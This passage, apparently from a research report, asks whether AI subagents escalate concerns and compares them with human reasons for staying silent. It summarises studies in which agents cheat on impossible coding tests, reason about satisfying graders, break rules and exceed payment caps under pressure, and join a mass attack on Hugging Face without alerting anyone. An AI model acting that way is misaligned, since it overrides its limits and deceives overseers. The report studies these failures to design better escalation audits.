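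In these tests, a model that doubts its answer is more likely to hand the task over, whereas hospital clinicians who doubted their own judgement were less likely to challenge a colleague. Challenging a colleague means telling them they are wrong, while handing over only requires the model to admit that it doesn't know. A model that readily asks for help might still carry out a harmful instruction that it fully understands, so a high score for help-seeking is weak evidence that it would stop a job.

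Even an agent that has to escalate may not know whom to contact. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test conversation in which the refund policy required a customer service agent to refer a case to a supervisor. The agent asked the customer for the supervisor's email address. The customer pointed out that they didn't have a supervisor, so the agent apologised and promised that its own supervisor would be in touch within one business day. A researcher who counted promises like this as escalations could be including cases that never reached anyone.

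### Leaving a conversation

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models a way to leave a conversation rather than ask. They had various models continue real conversations between people and chatbots. A model could leave by calling a tool, writing a set phrase or saying so when asked whether it wanted to.

The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and how it could leave, so no single figure describes how often AI models use an exit. In a further set of artificial situations, where the researchers expected some models to leave, the rate also varied with how the option to leave was worded.

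Ensign and colleagues think these rates overstate how often models would leave in practice. A model's tendency to leave depended heavily on which model had written the earlier replies in the conversation, which could inflate the rates up to fourfold. The prompt also produced false positives in 22% of cases. After allowing for both problems, they estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

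Like a drilling firm's count of stops, the 0.06% figure doesn't show how often a model uses the exit when it has reason to. Most ordinary chats presumably give a model no reason to leave, so even 0.06% could mean that it leaves almost every time it has one.

Leaving is also a poor substitute for escalation. A worker who exercises the Canadian right to refuse has to report it, which starts an investigation. A model that ends a chat avoids taking part, but ending the chat doesn't by itself report the problem to anyone, and the user can take the same request to another model.

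### How often Claude Code stops to ask

The best figures on everyday work come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software on a user's instructions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it.

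Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks also contain more to be unsure about. Suppose a simple task has one unclear point on average and a complex task has five, and Claude asks 0.2 questions on the simple task and 0.5 on the complex one. Claude would then ask two and a half times as often on complex tasks, but it would ask about only 10% of the unclear points, down from 20% on simple tasks. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the results.

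The reasons for stopping are more informative. These were the common ones in a sample of 500,000 completed turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages):

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
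| To get approval before taking an action | 11% |

Only the last of these looks much like a worker checking before a risky step, and even that group probably includes many routine confirmations. The two groups in which Claude needed test results or access make up a third of the total. In those cases it may have stopped because it couldn't continue, so they provide little evidence of whether it would stop a job it could finish. Claude also sorted the cases itself, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

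Claude Code has another safeguard that doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, which is that by default the user must approve each action before it happens. New users turn on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced do so in more than 40%. With automatic approval on, Claude's own questions matter more. Experienced users still monitor Claude to some extent, interrupting about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

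In the interactive sessions, somebody was usually there to answer. That is less true of the agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. In separate data on these agents, a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% of those on the most complex. If these agents also have more questions on harder tasks, somebody is less likely to be there to answer them.

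Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. This training is meant to instil the habit of asking, whereas a stop-work card only gives permission to stop. It is more like how new operators learned at the water utility, where colleagues taught them which jobs to hand back and nobody cited a policy. Anthropic only observed Claude in use, so the study can't show how much of the asking is due to this training.

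### Agents that work with other agents

HiL-Bench and the Claude Code study both examine agents that can turn to a person. A subagent usually reports instead to its orchestrator, the agent that assigned the work. The orchestrator may settle a question without telling anyone. If a subagent raised half of its concerns and the orchestrator passed on half of those, a human would hear about a quarter of all its concerns.

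There is less evidence on how agents treat one another. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a classification of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. Two of these resemble staying silent: failing to ask for clarification and withholding information. Other researchers have since applied these two categories, with very different results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports rates of 6.8% for failing to ask and 0.8% for withholding information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) found withheld information in 18.5% of conversations.

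The figures probably have different denominators. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the rates for the six kinds of failure between agents add up exactly to the category's total. Since a single conversation can contain several failures, this suggests that each rate is a share of all failures rather than of conversations. If so, withholding information was rare compared with other failures, but the rate doesn't show how often it happened.

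The tasks and models also differ. The 18.5% figure comes from three small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and some of their tasks required agents to share facts that only one of them had. Much larger models may do better.

After the researchers trained these small models to exchange information more effectively, agents ignored their teammates less often and were less likely to proceed without clarification. But they still withheld information in 18.7% of conversations, practically the same as before. Agents seem able to learn to ask and listen more without sharing more. However, another AI model, GPT-5-mini, did the labelling. It labelled whole conversations, so "withholding" doesn't imply that an agent knowingly held something back, and the agent may not have realised that a fact mattered to the others.

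*AgentAsk* (2025) describes how one agent's mistake can pass to the next in a message and eventually cause the whole system to fail. It proposes a separate module that checks for problems when one agent hands work to another and asks for clarification if necessary. This module would be redundant if agents reliably asked on their own, but the proposal doesn't measure how often they fail to ask.

### Whether any agent in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human

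In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages on a shared board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many recognised that this was outside their assigned task.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting people to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity, or had tried to. It found between three and six real examples, fewer than one transcript in 200, and none of those agents went on to alert anyone.

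It is unclear whether the agents had a working way to contact a person. One agent wondered in its reasoning whether it could notify someone and concluded, "No user." If they didn't, the incident doesn't show agents ignoring an escalation channel, and it can't be used to calculate how often they use one. But METR found that agents didn't look for a way to report, even after remarking that they couldn't see one.

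Another agent considered reporting exposed credentials and decided that this wasn't its task. Swiss medical residents gave a similar reason for not challenging a senior colleague, but unlike the agent, they were leaving it to a particular person, a supervisor.

These explanations come from a handful of transcripts, as summarised by an AI model. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The search could have missed a few attempts to alert someone, but probably not hundreds.

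Finding no reports in 1,300 transcripts is weaker evidence about AI agents in general than it looks, because the transcripts aren't independent. About 95% of the agents ran on a single unreleased research model, and they read one another's messages, so the transcripts are more like repeated observations of one worker than a survey of many. If they were independent, we could conclude that the true reporting rate was very probably below 0.3%.

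OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also frequently reasoned about how to satisfy the program that would grade them. Such reasoning is a problem for controlled tests too. A model might use an escalation channel to earn a reward from the grader, or ignore it to avoid losing marks for an unfinished task. Its behaviour in the test would then be a poor guide to what it does at work.

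According to OpenAI, the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. A water crew that couldn't do a job would have handed it back, knowing that a better-equipped crew could take over, but an agent that gave up could not expect anyone to take over and would presumably have received a failing mark.

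Agents did ask one another for help. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an earlier case from May 2026 in which an agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed. The agent left a note asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. It raised the problem, but not with anyone responsible for the task.

During the July attack, some agents treated the message board as an authority they could take concerns to. One agent found a private key in some logs and posted a call for urgent containment to the board. Hundreds of the agents reading the board were taking part in the attack.

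## What the human evidence implies for AI subagents

A subagent has no career to lose, but several other human reasons for silence seem to have counterparts in AI agents. In tests, some agents gave up correct answers when others disagreed, left safety to the rest of the team, or cheated on tasks they could not finish honestly. Subagents may therefore also fail to use a written permission to escalate. But developers can address this in a way employers can't, by training an agent directly to follow a rule.

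### Human reasons and possible AI counterparts

| Reason for silence | Human evidence | Possible AI counterpart | Observed in AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for career or reputation | 12 of 40 employees in Milliken's study feared a label such as "troublemaker" | No direct one, but training that rewards only finished tasks could have a similar effect | No, this is conjecture |
| Futility | 10 of the same 40 thought speaking up was pointless | The orchestrator overrules what subagents report | Overruling yes, silence because of it no |
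| Doubt about one's judgment | 13 of the 40 mentioned inexperience or low rank | An agent drops a correct answer when others disagree | Yes, in two of three models |
| Belief that someone else will act | Swiss residents left it to their supervisor | An agent treats safety as outside its part of the task | Yes, in teams of Claude models |
| Pressure to finish | Some Swiss cancer staff were too busy to object | An agent breaks a rule to meet a target | Rule-breaking yes, silence because of it no |
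| Not knowing that the right covers the case | Mostly a practitioner's opinion | The orchestrator doesn't pass on the rule about escalating | Only with other instructions |
| No other way to finish the job | Water crews ignored checklist items that no crew could meet | An agent cheats on an impossible task | Yes |

Of the human reasons for staying silent, fear applies least to subagents. A subagent usually starts each task afresh, so it has no promotion to worry about and no memory of being ignored by an orchestrator. Rewarding only finished tasks could still teach it not to escalate. In the HiL-Bench study, rewarding good questions improved the questions a model asked, which makes this plausible, but the study did not test it. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, that agents under pressure mistake a justified refusal for failure. Its tests use deadlocks between a task and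 a rule, such as an urgent trip when air travel is forbidden.

Futility as a reason for silence also applies only in part to subagents. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), orchestrators sent factual questions to subagents that could search the web. One subagent correctly reported that a novel came out in 2016, but the orchestrator put the date at 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." A nurse who is overruled like this may stop speaking up. The next subagent has no record of this, so it has no reason to give up, but the orchestrator may overrule it in the same way.

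Agents besides orchestrators also fail to use what others tell them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies 1,702 transcripts with coordination failures. In 219 of them (13%), the final step produced a wrong answer despite signals from the agents involved.

Doubt has a closer counterpart in AI models. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that other AI models supported a wrong answer. With two simulated peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one set of tasks and to 23% on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave in, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. In one setting, the reasoning was sound in 68% of cases but only 23% of the final answers were correct, so the models had often worked out the right answer and then not given it. This is closer to human silence than overlooking a problem would be. However,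 the peers existed only in the prompt, and Shehata and Li acknowledge that they can't separate conformity from leaving the work to others.

The best evidence on leaving safety to others comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

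With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. With the two least capable models, the gaps were one and five points. But in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a team safer or more dangerous.

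On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview's teams tested the finished system less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Across all five models, the average gap between teams and single agents was 24 points. Srinivasan and colleagues found that adjusting for testing and discovery removed about 30% of this gap, and that also adjusting for attempts to fix the harm removed another 54% of the original gap. More than half of the gap therefore seems to arise after an agent has noticed the problem, which is also when failing to use a right to speak up or stop work causes harm. But this statistical adjustment does not prove the cause, an AI model labelled the transcripts, and the link was weaker in the recommender task.

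Agents under pressure to finish often break rules. Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents performance targets, and many broke ethical, legal or safety constraints to meet them. When asked later, some models judged their own conduct unethical, but this doesn't show that they had recognised the problem at the time and kept quiet.

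The closest parallel to the water crews is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions told agents to stop and point out any flawed test, but GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time on one set of these tasks.

The researchers then let agents end the task by flagging it for a human, and GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The same models faced the same tasks with and without this channel, which comes close to the trial that nobody has run on people. But the researchers also told the agents when to use the channel, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having one. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

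### The objection that agents can learn the rule

Employers can't easily remove the reasons people stay silent, but a developer may be able to train a subagent until it follows a written rule. If so, the human evidence is of little use for predicting what subagents will do.

The strongest support for this objection comes from *Act or Escalate?* (2026). A small Qwen model made the right choice 62% of the time, and 64% when told how bad a mistake would be and how bad escalating would be. After training on worked examples, it was right almost every time, a far larger improvement than any workshop on speaking up has achieved.

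Sometimes changing the wording of the instructions is enough. On a simpler set of impossible programming tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% this way. The strictest version told the model to "STOP" if it found a flawed test and not to write code around the flaw.

But each question gave the Qwen model a figure for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, which a subagent rarely has. The model only had to compare that figure with the costs. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made up its own estimates and its accuracy fell to about 84%. A subagent deleting invoices isn't told how likely it is to have misunderstood the job. Training can teach it how to act on a doubt, but it must first notice that something is wrong.

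Agents also break rules that they can read. In *EAIR* (2026), groups of agents dealing with a simulated customer could approve payments of up to $20 themselves, within a shared cap of $40 a quarter. The cap was available to them, but they exceeded it in 48 of 60 trials. In 47 of those, several agents had made payments that were each within the individual limit. This pattern occurred in 70% of trials under mild pressure to meet targets and 87% under strong pressure, although with 30 trials in each group the difference could be due to chance.

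Srinivasan and colleagues tested two rules that resemble human safety policies. One required any coding agent with a safety concern to escalate it to the manager agent. The other stated that each agent was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, much as a stop-work policy does. Neither reliably closed the gap on the sepsis task. The escalation rule may have failed because agents that never test the finished system have little to escalate. Both rules were only instructions, so the result doesn't show that training would fail.

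The objection is therefore right about rates. The RAD Group's 39% figure for industrial workers can't predict how often a subagent will escalate, and even two AI models can differ enormously in how often they do. But the human evidence can suggest where a channel is likely to fail, and developers can then test for those failures.

Researchers also disagree about how far the study of human organisations applies to AI agents. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that it applies closely. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, much as a person has limited attention and memory, so the paper concludes that designers should work on the structure of the group rather than on training individual agents. The comparison is reasonable, but the Qwen result is a good reason not to dismiss training. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*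 (2025) takes the milder position that developers should adapt organisational principles to the ways agents differ from people.

*Harder Than the Task* (2026) draws on organisation theory but warns that some of the theory's assumptions, including self-interest and limited rationality, might not hold for agents. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". They divide work and pass it on as people do, but without motives, trust, jobs or moral responsibility. Their behaviour depends instead on their prompts, memory, tools and permissions. In Liu's simulations and tests, groups modelled on human teams often performed worse when the extra handovers lost information.

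Liu's distinction fits the table best. Only someone with a career can fear for it, and there is no sign of that fear in subagents. But whenever several agents share work, they can lose an instruction or treat a fault as another agent's job.

### How to design the channel

When a subagent stops, it should hand the task over so that the work still gets done. A written permission to stop is of little use if the only choices are to complete the whole task or fail it. The water crews returned jobs easily because another crew could finish them, and GPT-5 cheated far less once it could pass an impossible task to a human. In the duplicate-invoice example, the subagent could send the two invoices that don't match to the owner and finish the rest of the folder.

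Handovers can also work partway through a task. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) let a small coding model pass its work to a larger one before it had finished writing. For the same cost, this gave better results than waiting for the small model to finish and then deciding whether to use the larger one.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When a person took over because a question was beyond the AI agent's abilities, the chat lasted 19.1% longer than one a person handled from the start, with no clear difference in quality. Handovers for emotional reasons went worse. This suggests an agent should hand over when it reaches the limit of its abilities, before the customer loses patience.

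Subagents also need a way to send serious concerns directly to a responsible person, in messages that the orchestrator can't edit or withhold. Many hospital nurses take their concerns to a manager, but most nurse managers in Crucial Learning's 2010 survey had not confronted the colleague who worried them most. An orchestrator can also fail to act on a concern, especially if its own instruction caused the problem.

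The evidence from AI teams supports this only indirectly. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues got better results when they made one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager agent also set out the safety requirements in a document. But the lead was another copy of the same model, so it could share the team's blind spots. The experiment shows the value of giving one agent clear authority, but it didn't test giving agents a direct line to a human.

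The escalation channel and its triggers belong in the standing instructions that developers give every subagent, so that they don't depend on the orchestrator passing them on. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent sees only what the orchestrator writes in each request. In one case the orchestrator left out the name of a data field, and the resulting software never read the contract it was supposed to review. An orchestrator could leave out an escalation rule in the same way, although the strongest models in the test never left out the field.

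Escalation triggers should be specific. "Escalate if two invoices share a number but not an amount" is easier to apply than "escalate if anything seems unsafe". The Chemical Safety Board wanted similarly fixed criteria for shutting down refineries. But clear instructions may not be enough. One of the subagents in *Lost in Delegation* could not open a web page and didn't tell the orchestrator, which kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. When Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report such failures, results improved only a little.

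### An audit with planted faults

A written policy doesn't show whether subagents use the channel for raising concerns, so developers have to measure its use. They can plant faults in realistic tasks, as researchers do in hospital simulations, and record what happens to each one.

A developer gives subagents 200 tasks, each with one planted fault that they should escalate. The subagents notice 120 of the faults and escalate 48.

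- Noticing rate: 120 ÷ 200 = 60%
- Use rate: 48 ÷ 120 = 40% of the noticed faults
- Overall rate: 48 ÷ 200 = 24% of all faults

Subagents need better ways to detect the 80 faults they didn't notice, such as a more capable model, access to the original documents or an instruction to test the finished work. A better escalation channel wouldn't help with these. For the 72 faults that subagents noticed but didn't escalate, they need clearer triggers, an easier handover or training that rewards justified escalations. The overall rate shows how much protection the channel gives, but not which of these changes is needed.

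| Change (invented figures) | Noticed | Escalated | Share of all faults escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 48 | 24% |
| Noticing rate rises to 90% | 180 | 72 | 36% |
| Use rate rises to 80% | 120 | 96 | 48% |
| Both | 180 | 144 | 72% |

The developer should also record who receives each escalation. If all 48 go to the orchestrator and it passes on only half, 24 reach a human, or about 12% of the faults. Subagents would then need a way to escalate past the orchestrator, because training them further would not make it pass on more of their reports.

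The number of noticed faults, 120, is the hardest to establish. An agent's written reasoning may not mention everything that affected its behaviour, and asking it afterwards may draw its attention to a fault it had missed. For example, a later question could make the models that condemned their own conduct in Li's tests seem to have known all along. The use rate would be 60% if only 80 faults had been noticed and 30% if 160 had. The overall rate would be 24% in either case, so the developer should report both rates.

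Even with a perfect count, the margin of error on 48 out of 120 extends from about 31% to 49%. The range would be wider if many tasks were near copies of one another.

The audit also needs tasks without faults, because a subagent that escalated everything would score 100% on the planted ones. Suppose the developer adds 200 fault-free tasks and the subagents escalate 20 of them, or 10%. Faults are much rarer in ordinary work than in the audit. If one task in 50 has a fault, 10,000 tasks would produce 48 justified escalations and 980 needless ones. Each false alarm takes up somebody's time and makes them more likely to dismiss the next escalation. The developer would then need to narrow the triggers and rerun the planted faults to check that the use rate hasn't fallen. Somebody must also answer every justified concern, or the fault will remain.

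The developer can measure the effect of the written permission by running the same tasks with the channel always available but including the permission in a randomly chosen half of the runs. If subagents escalate 24% of the faults with the permission and 22% without it, the permission has very little effect.
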